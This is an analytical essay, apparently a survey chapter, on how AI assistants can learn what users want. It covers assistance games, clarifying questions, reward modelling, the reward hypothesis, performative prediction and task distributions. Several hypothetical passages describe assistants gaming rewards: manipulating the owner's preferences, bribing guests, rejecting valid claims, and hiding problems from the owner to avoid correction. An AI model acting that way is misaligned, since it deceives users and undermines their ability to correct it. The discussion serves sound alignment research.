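Most usage figures don't show the order of tasks, so they miss how one request builds on another. A follow-up such as "Do the same for the others" would probably get the same label as the draft reply it refers to. In a count of 332 work activities, a month in which each of the owner's requests builds on the last can look identical to a month of unrelated ones. A request to watch for an email until Friday might count as correspondence, with no record that the assistant has to keep watching for several days.

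The companies also decide which conversations to count, and outsiders usually can't draw a different sample because the conversations are private. OpenAI's consumer figures exclude businesses, its estimates of task size cover only people who allow training on their data, and the Copilot study by Tomlinson and colleagues covers only the United States. WildChat is open to anyone, but its users are unusual.

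No sample of conversations includes the requests that people never made. Tomlinson and colleagues found that people brought an activity to Copilot more often when Copilot could help with a larger part of it (a correlation of 0.64). They suggest that users have discovered where AI is most useful. People may equally have stopped asking for things Copilot did badly, in which case the figures partly reflect its past limits.

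Scientists' use of Claude shows a similar gap between what people ask for and what they need. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* describes a November 2026 study of 207,049 sessions. Data analysis accounted for 33.7 per cent of Claude sessions and 48.1 per cent of Claude Code sessions, although Anthropic estimated that researchers spend 27.6 per cent of their time on it. The scientists Anthropic surveyed ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data above data analysis in importance to their results.

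If the guesthouse owner's assistant could not read her email last year, she had no reason to ask it to watch for the supplier's answer, so last year's logs don't record that she wanted this. Copilot's users changed their habits very little, so she might not think to ask this year either.

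## Requests whose aim becomes clear only during the work

Message counts also don't show how much of a request arrives after the work has begun. *PersonaForge* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined about 16,000 sessions with AI agents, half from public collections and half from the logs of an in-house assistant. The user sent more than one message in 75.9 per cent of the sessions, and the median for those sessions was 10. Yet the in-house assistant's training data consisted entirely of single requests.

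By a rough count, users corrected the agent in 38.7 per cent of the sessions with several messages. A program searched follow-up messages for words such as "wrong", "error" and "fix", so it would count "now fix the footer" as a correction. It also found corrections in 2 per cent of sessions with only one user message, which should be impossible if it searched only follow-ups.

What people say next depends on what the assistant has just done. Lv and colleagues trained a model on 6,300 conversations with simulated users who revealed their needs gradually and reacted to its work. Its score on 138 test tasks rose from 76.2 to 80.3 out of 100. Training on the same amount of recorded conversation with real users gave 75.6, perhaps because the recorded messages could not respond to the model. (The test also used simulated users, which may have favoured the first method.)

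### The same task from different people

In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a language model play 44 different people requesting help with 74 web-browsing tasks. Each simulated person read the original instruction and then made the request in their own words. The agent saw only that request and could ask up to five questions. Across nine models, the average share of requirements met fell from 0.689 with the original instruction to 0.441 with the simulated person's request.

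It would be natural to blame what the users left out, but that was the main cause in only about a sixth of the runs that lost points:

| Main cause | Share of runs that lost points |
|---|---|
| The agent acted on what the user said but got a requirement wrong | 59.9% |
| The user never mentioned the requirement | 17.1% |
| The user had asked the agent to stop before the last step | 11.2% |
| The agent stopped early on its own | 9.7% |
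| The agent ignored something the user had said | 2.1% |

Stopping when the user asks is not really a failure, even if the original test counts it as one. In one run, an older user hiring a freelancer wanted to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent anything. The agent stopped before sending the offer, so it failed the original test, but the user rated it 5 out of 5. Even when agents met every requirement of the original task, the simulated users gave the top rating only 62.7 per cent of the time.

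### Unstated, unformed and changing aims

All the simulated users in PersonaCUABench had read the full instruction, so they knew what outcome they were after. The guesthouse owner may be in any of three positions:

- *Her aim is unstated.* She never refunds more than one night, but has not told the assistant. One question would bring this out.
- *Her aim is unformed.* She does not know whether she wants a warm or a firm reply to the complaint. If the assistant asks, she may pick one just to give an answer, then dislike the draft.
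- *Her aim changes.* She wants to refuse a refund, but the assistant discovers that the site charged the guest twice. Now she wants to apologize.

The apology may be a smaller change in her aim than it seems. If she wanted all along to treat guests fairly, she has only learned a new fact. Her aim changes more deeply if a month of reading warm drafts makes her want to run a friendlier guesthouse than she had planned.

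### A game in which only one player knows the reward

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a formal model of help for someone whose aim is unstated. It is an *assistance game*, in which a person and a machine share one reward function that only the person knows at the start. The designer specifies:

- a set of world states, S
- a set of actions for the person and another for the machine
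- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- a set Θ of possible wants, each written θ
- a reward R(s, a, b; θ), which depends on the state s, the person's action a, the machine's action b and the want θ
- a starting distribution over states and wants, which both players know
- a discount factor γ

At the start of the game, a state is drawn at random along with a parameter θ, which represents what the person wants and is visible only to them. At each step, the person and the machine both see the state, act, observe each other's actions and receive the same reward. The best pair of policies has the highest expected discounted return. Because the shared reward depends on θ, the machine has a reason to learn it and the person has a reason to teach it.

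Teaching a machine what she wants can require a person to act differently than she would alone. In one example from the paper, the person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while the machine watches. The machine then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so she would make two staples if she were alone. But the machine would then infer that she strongly prefers staples and make 90, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. She should therefore make one of each, since the 4.1 she gains from the machine's production outweighs the 0.02 she loses on her own two items.

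Older methods of *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infer a reward from behaviour, assume that the person acts as if unobserved. They therefore miss behaviour meant to teach, as when the owner edits a draft more carefully than one reply requires so that the assistant will learn her style.

Games in which the players have different information are usually very hard to solve. This one can be simplified because the want, θ, is the only thing that one player knows and the other doesn't. It can be treated as a problem for an imaginary coordinator who directs both players without seeing θ. At each step, the coordinator chooses an action for the machine and a rule that tells the person what to do for each possible want. The coordinator then sees what the person did and updates the probabilities of the wants using Bayes' rule.

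This is a POMDP with a single decision-maker. The hidden state is the pair (s, θ), and the person's action is the observation. The best policy depends only on the current world state and the probabilities assigned to what the person might want, so the machine can discard the rest of the conversation once it has updated those probabilities.

The shortcut still leaves a large problem. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that the number of possible rules is the number of the person's actions raised to the power of the number of wants. With five possible messages and ten possible wants, there are 5¹⁰ rules, nearly ten million. Researchers have since found much faster methods, but *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still describes this kind of planning as intractable for a machine that has to respond as it goes. Real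 users also don't follow a coordinator's rules. A designer can instead assume that people express each want in some fixed way, which makes the person part of the environment.

### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose the owner writes "Do the same for the others", and the assistant assigns probability 0.7 to her meaning the remaining complaints and 0.3 to her meaning every guest who lost a room. Acting on the right reading is worth 1, acting on the wrong one −1, and asking a question subtracts 0.2 for the time and patience it takes.

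Act at once: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

Ask first: 1 − 0.2 = 0.8

The assistant should ask. If the likelier reading has probability p, acting on it has an expected value of 2p − 1, and asking is better until p exceeds 0.9. At the 88 per cent estimated earlier from the owner's choice of words, acting has an expected value of 0.76, slightly less than asking.

The threshold also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a wrong reading causes a loss of L instead of 1, the assistant should ask unless p is above 1 − 0.2/(1 + L). A wrong batch of unsent drafts might do almost no harm, which puts the threshold at about 0.8, so an assistant that is 88 per cent sure should write them without asking. If it is about to send the emails and a mistake would cause a loss of 9, it should ask unless it is at least 98 per cent sure.

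This calculation assumes that the answer makes the user's aim clear. Suppose it does so with probability h and otherwise gives the assistant no new information. Asking is then worth 0.4 + 0.6h − 0.2, which exceeds the 0.4 from acting without asking only if h is above one third. Agents often ask about the wrong thing. In PersonaCUABench, only 24 per cent of their 609 questions concerned a requirement that the user had left out.

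When Li and colleagues forced GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting, its score on the reworded requests did not improve (0.434 before and 0.421 after). On tasks that involved acting on a website, its score with the original instruction fell from 0.583 to 0.472 because the simulated user's answers added constraints that were not in the instruction.

People may also invent an answer when pressed. If the owner has not decided between a warm and a firm reply, her answer is a poor guide to what she will approve. Suppose the assistant again favours one reading at 0.7, and her answer matches her eventual choice with probability q. Following the answer is worth 2q − 1 − 0.2, so asking is better than acting only if q is above 0.8.

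Showing her a short version of each reply might work better. If she then has a 95 per cent chance of picking the one she will stand by, and we subtract 0.3 for the burden of reading both, the drafts are worth 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, compared with 0.4 for guessing.

### What the assistance game takes as fixed

An assistance game can include drafts, since a draft is an action that produces information. But by definition the person knows θ from the start. To represent a person who discovers what she wants by reading drafts, the designer has to hide θ from her too. Her private reactions to the drafts are then further information that the machine lacks, so the shortcut of reducing the game to a POMDP no longer works.

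The owner's preference also stays fixed during the game. A designer could let it change as part of the state, but would then have to decide which version to score against. Suppose the owner likes personal replies, and the assistant writes them well enough to earn 0.6 each. If replies are scored by her current preference, the assistant could spend one message persuading her that a template is just as good, then earn 1 for every later message. Over ten messages, persuasion would earn 9 and personal replies 6. Scoring everything by her original preference removes this incentive, but also leaves the assistant no incentive to adapt when she changes her mind for a good reason. Someone has to decide which changes are legitimate, because the mathematics doesn't determine this.

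Someone also has to specify the possible wants and their starting probabilities. If these include only a warm reply and a firm one, the assistant can become very confident about which she prefers and never consider that she would rather phone the guest.

The horizon matters because one answer can apply to several jobs. If the owner's answer will apply to 20 similar jobs, and she gives no other feedback along the way, asking is worthwhile unless the assistant is already at least 99.5 per cent sure. If the episode ends after one job, the threshold is 90 per cent. A developer who trains on short episodes would therefore teach the assistant to ask too rarely about lasting preferences.

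In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, Hadfield-Menell called the 2016 game the simplest base case of assistance and noted that real situations involve many people and rewards that change. Hadfield-Menell described assistance games in general as "first and foremost" a tool for analysis, which could help researchers identify what is likely to go wrong but gave no direct recipe for building a system.

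### Learning the reward from a user's judgements

In 2018, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, by Leike, Krueger and colleagues, set out a more practical programme for creating agents that behave in accordance with a user's intentions. Its formal problem is a POMDP without a reward function, plus some way for the user to communicate with the agent. As the agent acts, the user gives feedback on its behaviour, and a reward model learns what to achieve by learning to predict that feedback. At the same time, the agent learns how to achieve it through reinforcement learning on the model's rewards.

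The programme depends on the assumption that a network can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, much as it can learn to tell cats from dogs without a definition of either. It also assumes that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues mention yes-or-no questions as an exception, because checking the answer can be as hard as finding it unless the user also asks for an explanation.

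If judging is easier, this approach suits an unformed aim, because the owner only has to recognize the right reply to a complaint, not describe it.

Changing aims are harder to handle. Suppose she approves warm replies in May and firm ones in July. A reward model that is given only the complaint and the reply will learn a compromise that may suit her in neither month. It can learn the change if its input also includes the date, or the run of dishonest claims that hardened her attitude, but it then has to predict what she will want in August. Leike and colleagues deal with one agent and one user, and set aside how to combine the wishes of several people.

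Silver and Sutton instead propose a reward network that combines measured results and uses the user's feedback to correct how they are combined. They describe this as two-level optimization, in which the lower level optimizes the measured signals and the upper level optimizes the user's feedback. A little human feedback could then direct a great deal of learning. They expect people to correct a bad reward step by step, as a manager changes a target that employees have learned to game, though they admit that a perfect result isn't guaranteed.

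Changing the mixture helps only if some mixture is safe to maximize. The guesthouse's signals might include review scores, repeat bookings and refunds. An assistant that maximized review scores could bribe guests, and one that minimized refunds could reject valid claims. Combining the signals would discourage the crudest tricks, but none of them measures whether the assistant told guests the truth, and the owner's satisfaction doesn't measure it either if she never finds out about a lie.

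Step-by-step correction also requires an agent that does not interfere with it. Cursor's developers could fix Composer's habit of asking needless questions once they had spotted it. An agent that was much better at planning might foresee that its owner would change its reward if she noticed a problem, and so hide the problem from her.

Silver and Sutton anticipate this objection and argue that an agent could recognize human distress and change its behaviour. But that is reassuring only if the agent's reward gives it a reason to prevent the distress itself, not just the visible signs. Nobody has proved that every mixture of signals would fail this way, and today's agents are mostly easier to correct than the planner imagined here. Still, the proposal doesn't include a specific reward function that avoids the problem.

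### Whether an undecided person has a reward function

Each of these methods looks for a single numerical reward that represents what someone wants. According to the reward hypothesis, one always exists. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact conditions a person's goals must meet for this to be true.

They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, or between gambles over histories. The preferences must satisfy five axioms:

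1. *Completeness*: for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. *Transitivity*: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
3. *Independence*: if she prefers A to B, she still does when someone mixes each with the same chance of C.
4. *Continuity*: if she ranks A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
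5. *Temporal γ-indifference*: if the same event comes before two histories, it multiplies the strength of her preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that event.

If the first four hold, a utility u measures how good each history is, and the reward for an event can be the amount by which it raises u. But calculating that reward may require a complete memory of everything that came before. The fifth axiom makes it possible for the reward to depend only on the latest event. Writing t for an event and h for the history that follows it,

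u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

This is the return with a discount that varies from one transition to the next, as in White's formula. Bowling and colleagues prove that such a reward and discount exist if and only if all five axioms hold.

Ordinary preferences can violate the axioms. Suppose the owner wants as many bookings as possible, provided that refunds average no more than £100 a week. Plan A costs £80 a week in refunds and brings 3 bookings, while plan B costs £120 and brings 5. She prefers A because B exceeds the limit. Now suppose each plan is replaced by a coin flip between that plan and a week with no refunds or bookings. The averages become £40 and 1.5 bookings for A, and £60 and 2.5 bookings for B. Both are now within the limit, so her preference switches to B, which violates the independence axiom.

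She wants replies that open in different ways. This violates the fifth axiom, because the best opening for the second reply depends on how the first one opened.

Completeness is the hardest axiom to reconcile with an undecided user. It requires her to prefer either a warm reply or a firm one, or to be indifferent between them, so it rules out having no view. A small improvement to one reply can show whether she is indifferent or has no view. Suppose the assistant adds a voucher for a free coffee to the warm reply, and she thinks this makes it slightly better. If she had been indifferent, she should now prefer the warm reply with the voucher to the firm one. If she still cannot choose, she was not indifferent, and no single number for each reply can represent her attitude. If a designer gave the two original replies equal rewards anyway, and added a small reward for the voucher, the assistant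 would send her guests the warm reply with the voucher even though she does not prefer it to the firm one.

Abel and colleagues raise a similar doubt when they ask how anyone could measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale, and they want researchers to consider other ways of describing goals. Bowling and colleagues mention sets of axioms that omit completeness. They also answer the objection that people behave irrationally by distinguishing a person's goals from what she does to pursue them. That answer applies to an owner who ranks the replies and then picks the wrong one by mistake, but not to an owner who has no ranking.

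A defender of the hypothesis can say that the user already has a ranking of the two replies and discovers it by reading the drafts. In that case, the assistance game needs only the changes already described. Alternatively, the defender can count the user's decision as part of the history. The user may not be able to rank the two replies, but she clearly prefers a history in which she chooses to one in which the assistant chooses for her. The assistant can then earn its reward by preparing both drafts and waiting for her decision.

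This second defence seems good enough for much everyday work, but it weakens when the way the assistant presents the drafts affects which one she picks. If she tends to approve whichever draft she reads first, the assistant partly decides for her by choosing the order, and it has no ranking of hers to guide that choice.

### Means mistaken for ends

Even someone with perfectly consistent preferences can mislead a system that learns from her choices. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine a woman who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables, her assistant should cook them more often, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream.

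They use a very small MDP to show how harmful this confusion can be, and it applies easily to the guesthouse. Suppose the owner can apply for a tourism award. Preparing the application takes a day and has a reward of −1. The award arrives the next day and has a reward of 20. An average of 15 ordinary days, each with a reward of 0, then pass before she can apply again. The cycle takes 17 days on average and yields a total reward of 19, or about 1.1 per day.

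An assistant observes that its owner would rather work on an application than have an ordinary day, and concludes that she enjoys the work. It therefore assigns preparation a reward of 2 per day, when the true reward is −1. It calculates that the full cycle earns 22 in 17 days, or 1.3 per day, while preparing forever earns 2 per day. So it keeps preparing the application and never submits it. The owner gets −1 per day, the worst possible result.

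More data would not necessarily correct the mistake. Marklund and colleagues consider a person who compares single steps by their immediate reward plus the reward she expects afterwards. A common method of learning rewards from such comparisons assumes that she considers only immediate reward. They prove that, under certain conditions on which steps she compares, this method learns her value function, a measure of how promising each state is, instead of her reward, even with unlimited data. When she compares longer stretches of behaviour, it learns a mixture of the two.

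The proof that this leads to the worst possible result applies only to the small example. Marklund and colleagues argue less formally that the danger extends to any environment where the best outcomes are rare and the unrewarding steps towards them are easy to repeat. Much office work is like this, since an assistant can redraft a plan or reorganize files repeatedly.

The same learned numbers would cause no harm in an agent that looked only one step ahead. On an ordinary day it would start an application whenever it could, because 2 is more than 0, and then submit it, because 20 is more than 2. MONA uses this by treating each step as its own episode. The owner's approval of a half-finished job is useful guidance about the next step, but it becomes harmful if a developer treats it as a reward for the agent to accumulate over months.

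## Whether a fixed distribution of tasks can stand for what users want

A developer who knew exactly what the guesthouse owner wanted from each request would still have to decide which requests to train and test the assistant on. The usual answer is a task distribution. Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, give the standard objective for language models as the average reward on prompts from a fixed distribution D, minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. Without the penalty, it is

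J = E[score on a task from D]

Judging assistants by J makes sense only if some D exists for which a high average score amounts to serving users well. That claim rests on six premises:

1. Someone can describe the space of tasks in advance.
2. Someone can give each task a weight.
3. The weights stay put.
4. The weights do not depend on the assistant.
5. Each task has a standard of success.
6. The average score is what matters.

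### Which tasks there are, and how much each one counts

A task includes the inbox, the software and the history as well as the words of the request, so "Do the same for the others" is a different task with every inbox. The set of all finite texts includes every request the owner will ever write, but it leaves out the rest of the task, and some of that doesn't exist yet. If a new booking platform opens next year, requests about it will involve screens and commands that nobody could have listed this year. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) separates unseen tasks in a familiar environment from unseen environments, which may differ in their states, actions and dynamics. The new platform would be an unseen environment. A developer can widen the space of tasks to include every possible program, but then has no sensible way to decide how likely each one is.

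The weights can decide which of two assistants is better. Suppose system X does very well on common requests and poorly on rare ones, while system Y is more even:

| | Common requests | Rare requests | Average if 90% are common | Average if 60% are common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.905 | 0.77 |
| System Y | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.845 | 0.83 |

X leads when more than 75 per cent of requests are common, and Y leads below that share. Someone who had measured all four scores perfectly still couldn't say which system was better without knowing what share of requests were common.

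Usage logs can provide a mix of tasks, but someone has to choose what to count. On the agent platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, the 5 per cent of sessions with the most calls to the model made 56.1 per cent of all calls. If those sessions are the "rare" requests in the table, X wins by 0.93 to 0.85 when each session counts equally, and Y wins by 0.82 to 0.70 when each call does. Neither count reflects how much harm a failure would do. Losing the booking records once a year does more damage than writing a clumsy email every week, so whoever sets the weights also has to judge how important each task is, which can't be read from the logs.

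The mix of requests also changes over time, as the falling share of writing among ChatGPT requests shows. If the share of common requests in the table drifted from 90 to 60 per cent, a developer who had chosen X would have the wrong system once the share fell below 75 per cent. This is a fairly mild problem for a *fixed* distribution, because the developer can measure the mix again each month and use the latest figures, provided that the changes have outside causes, such as the tourist season.

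### When the assistant changes the requests

Often they don't come from outside. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions *performative* and replace the fixed distribution D with D(m), the distribution that results from deploying model m. The quantity to make small is then the *performative risk*:

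PR(m) = E[loss of m on a case from D(m)]

A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining on those data would return the same model. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. The two can differ because a stable model only has to outperform other models on the data from its own deployment, and another model might do better on the data that its deployment would have produced.

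Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic can describe guests. Suppose two kinds of guest are equally common. A model predicts that the first kind will accept a template reply with probability 0.5 + m, and the second kind with probability 0.5 − m. The true probabilities are 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2m and 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.2m, so guests' behaviour shifts slightly towards the model's prediction. If m starts at 0, repeated retraining moves it to 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and it settles at 0.25. The predictions are then 0.75 and 0.25, which exactly match the true probabilities for the guests who receive them, and the average squared error is 0.1875.

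A model with m at one third has a lower error, 0.183, even though it wrongly predicts 0.83 for the first kind of guest when the true figure is 0.77. Its exaggerated predictions make the two kinds of guest differ more, which makes them easier to predict. So the stable model isn't optimal. The optimal model achieves its lower error partly by changing people, and the definition doesn't take into account whether the change is good for them.

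A similar problem can arise with the two systems in the table. Suppose the owner has 100 jobs a month, 60 common and 40 rare. If she has system X, which fails on half the rare jobs, she stops bringing most of them, so that 90 per cent of her requests are common. On that month's log, X beats Y by 0.905 to 0.845, and the developer keeps X. If she has Y, she brings all 100 jobs, and Y beats X on the resulting log by 0.83 to 0.77. The developer would therefore keep whichever system she already has, although X completes about 60 of her jobs and Y completes 83. Comparing each system's average on its own log would be worse, because X would win by 0.905 to 0.83 only because she has stopped bringing most of the jobs it does badly.

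Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if people's reaction to the model is weak enough compared with the curvature of the loss function. Otherwise, retraining can cycle. In their simplest example, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half and 1 whenever it predicts less, so the retrained model alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever. A traffic app that sends every driver to the clear road has the same problem.

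When the reaction is weak, the stable and optimal models are also close together. With a stronger reaction, retraining can still converge to a bad model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which the stable model has the highest performative risk of all the available models, by an arbitrarily large margin.

### Success, and whose average

Training on a distribution of tasks requires a way to score each one. Ye and colleagues assume a perfect source of reward that stays fixed during training. An owner who hasn't decided what she wants supplies no such standard when she sends her request. If the developer uses her later approval instead, and she is swayed by how the assistant presents its drafts, the standard depends on the assistant, just as the distribution's weights do.

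Even with perfect weights and scores, an average can hide a serious fault. If the rare requests in the table all come from the same tenth of the owners, X fails those owners half the time despite its excellent average.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies another such fault. A simulated mouse searches mazes for cheese, which is nearly always in the top-left corner. If the cheese is elsewhere in 1 maze in 100, a mouse that ignores cheese and runs to the corner succeeds 99 per cent of the time. Real training never finds the exact optimum, and if it stops within one percentage point of the best possible score, it may produce this mouse. In mazes where the cheese is elsewhere nine times out of ten, the same mouse succeeds 10 per cent of the time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, in general, training for a high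 average score can produce the wrong goal whenever the cases that would expose it are rarer than the margin by which training may fall short.

Their alternative is to train for the smallest *worst-case* regret, where regret is measured against the best policy for each maze. This is like letting an adversary choose the mazes after seeing the policy. Against the corner-seeking mouse, the adversary would always put the cheese somewhere other than the corner. A policy within one percentage point of the best by this criterion is also within one point of the best for every possible mix of the same mazes, so nobody has to decide how to weight them.

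If X and Y are the only systems available, X trails Y by as much as 0.30 when all requests are rare, while Y trails X by at most 0.10 when all are common. The worst-case rule therefore selects Y. If 99 per cent of requests are common, choosing Y loses almost 0.1 on the average request, which is a lot to give up to guard against a mix that may never occur.

In experiments, agents trained with regret-based methods pursued the right goal more reliably than agents trained on a fixed mix of tasks, though they still failed in some cases. These methods also assume that the developer can build the unusual cases once they are known and score them reliably. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in these cases.

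### The case for a broad distribution

Someone who trains on a fixed distribution can answer most of this by arguing that D only has to be broad enough to teach skills that carry over, and doesn't have to describe what users want. Schoolchildren, for example, learn arithmetic from invented sums that don't match the bills they will pay as adults. If the skills carry over completely, the exact weights hardly matter, and next year's booking platform poses little difficulty.

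Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how far skills carry over in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* They trained two small language models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, in one of five environments at a time and then tested them in all five. The environments included a simulated web shop, a search tool and a text version of the grid world BabyAI. Skills transferred very well within an environment. For example, training on only the easy shopping tasks raised the larger model's score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. But skills transferred poorly to other environments, where the models gained only 3.3 and 3.4 points on average, compared with about 51 and 41 points in the environment where they had trained.

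Training in one environment sometimes lowered scores in another. After training in BabyAI, the larger model's score in the web shop fell from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the model had learned to rely on the list. Training in the search environment, by contrast, raised the web-shop score by 18.5 points, because the model had learned to search for key details instead of pasting in the whole instruction. Transfer depends on the habits an environment rewards, which may be hard to guess from its subject.

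Five environments is a narrow distribution, and results improve with more. *Agent-World* (2026) increased the number of training environments from 0 to 1,978, and the average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4 to 38.5 per cent. Most of the improvement came from the first 500. *EnvFactory* (2026) also found that more environments helped with unseen tasks, and that 85 well-checked ones were enough to beat rival methods that used far more. Training in one subject can also improve performance in another. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), a model trained on 20,000 artificial problems in four coding environments did better on mathematics tests than one trained on 25,000 real programming-contest problems.

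*Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) describes a method that corrects an agent's reasoning during training, and reports one of the larger gains. On 179 tasks from families not used in training, the success rate rose from 54.3 to 62.9 per cent. The figures for the whole test imply that success on the 20 tasks targeted in training rose from about 26 to 86 per cent. The difference between these gains probably makes transfer look weaker than it is, because the targeted tasks were chosen for their difficulty and faults in the test environment made some of the other tasks impossible.

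Part of the skill may also come from the model's earlier training on text. Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, gave a model 2,048 attempts at each of a set of coding problems before any reinforcement learning, and it solved 69 per cent of them at least once. The best ordinary training method raised its single-attempt success rate to 64 per cent. That method could not get past 69 per cent, because the model receives no reward to learn from on a problem it never solves. Having the model write out varied strategies before acting raised the rate to 73 per cent. Ordinary training on D therefore mostly made the model more reliable at what it could already do occasionally. This fits the defender's position, since the earlier training covered an enormous range of subjects.

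The evidence supports training on a broad D more strongly than it supports the claim that a high average on D amounts to serving users well. If a system scored 1 on every request, there would be no need to weight the requests. Until one does, the choice between systems like X and Y depends on the mix of requests. General skill also doesn't determine what counts as success. An assistant can get better at writing both warm and firm replies without learning which one the owner will approve, though it may also get better at finding out.

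### Refreshing the distribution from use

The defender can also keep D up to date by sampling recent requests, though the feedback just described is a concern. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) finds this feedback in language-model systems too, where updating a model can change its future training data.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives the defender a surprisingly strong reply. Suppose 10 per cent of what makes people click on an item is its quality and 90 per cent is how prominently the platform displays it, which depends on the model's last prediction. Each round of retraining then gives

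new prediction = 0.1 × quality + 0.9 × old prediction

The old prediction's error shrinks by a tenth each round, so less than 10 per cent of it is left after 22 rounds, and the prediction converges to the true quality. The small part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model determines the final prediction because it shifts the prediction in the same direction every round. If the model's influence is so strong that predictions would grow without limit, a penalty on large predictions makes them converge. The predictions are then the wrong size but still rank the items correctly.

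This result depends on the influence being the same for every item. When it varies, Hardt's formula without the penalty has each prediction settle at its stable part divided by (1 − influence), as long as the influence is below 1. Suppose personal replies have a stable value of 0.2 and an influence of 0.2, because the assistant has little effect on how much people like them. Templates have a stable value of 0.1 but an influence of 0.9, because people easily get used to them. Personal replies settle at 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and templates at 0.1/0.1 = 1. Retraining therefore ranks templates far above personal replies, although the stable value of templates is half as large.

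The proof also requires that every kind of case keep appearing in the data, however rarely, and that the model be able to fit each kind without doing worse on another. The first condition fails when people stop making some kind of request altogether. A developer can add those requests back by hand, but has to learn about them from a source other than the logs. X and Y do not meet the second condition, because each is better than the other on one kind of request.

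### Distributions over histories and environments

A more thorough fix is to define D over whole histories. Each draw from D is then an owner, with her business, her habits and her way of reacting to good and bad work. The assistant's actions affect the owner's requests but not the distribution over owners. Changes in the mix of requests happen within a history, where the assistant can learn to handle them. Perdomo and colleagues grant that any performative prediction problem can be restated as a reinforcement learning problem in this way, though they think the restatement loses much of what makes such problems interesting and tractable.

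This version can choose correctly between X and Y. If the score for a month counts the jobs the owner did herself, Y wins 83 to 60. But someone would have to record those jobs, because they don't appear in a log of requests.

*Connect the Dots* (2026) takes a small step towards training on histories. Its agents learn from sequences of linked tasks in the same environment, four at a time in one experiment, so that what they find out in one task can help with the next. They improved on sequences of eight tasks, on harder versions of the same environments and, to some degree, in environments they had not seen. But these were preliminary experiments in small simulated settings, and whole months of use are much scarcer than single requests. The distribution over owners also depends somewhat on the assistant, because people who start using one next year will have picked up habits from this year's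 products.

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) takes a similar approach to environments. It averages performance over environments drawn from a distribution p(E), and argues that adding tasks inside one environment does not, in general, train an agent to adapt to others. This replaces the single fixed D with a distribution over environments, but someone still has to decide how common booking platforms are in p(E) compared with video games.

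### Letting a program choose the tasks

Other methods have no fixed mix of tasks. In *unsupervised environment design*, a program generates the training environments as the agent learns. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced the idea with three learners. An adversary builds the environments, a protagonist trains in them, and an antagonist tries the same ones. The adversary's reward is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's.

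This difference is used as an estimate of regret. The adversary gets no reward for a maze with no way out, because both learners score 0, or for a maze that both can solve. It is rewarded only for mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't, so it has to find harder ones as the protagonist improves. The resulting agents did better in unfamiliar environments than agents trained on random environments or against an adversary rewarded only for making them fail.

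Ye and colleagues adapted the idea to language models, with one model answering prompts that another part of the system creates. They had no antagonist, so they estimated regret by comparing the rewards of several answers to the same prompt. In one version, the estimate is the best answer's reward minus the average. If four answers earn 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, the estimate is 0.5, and the prompt is worth practising. If all four earn the same reward, whether 0.9 or 0.1, the estimate is 0. The system picks prompts with high estimates more often and writes variations on them. With no additional prompts from people, the method raised a 9-billion-parameter model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test built from difficult user prompts, from 51.6 to 60.1 per cent with one training algorithm and from 52.6 to 62.4 per cent with another.

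The estimate doesn't separate impossible prompts from prompts on which the model always fails in the same way, even though a better model might handle the latter easily.

Choosing tasks near the limit of an agent's ability seems more efficient than simply adding tasks. In *EnvHarness* (2026), agents drew written lessons from up to 300 programming environments. Lessons from environments aimed at the agent's current weaknesses helped more than lessons from the same number of ordinary or automatically generated environments.

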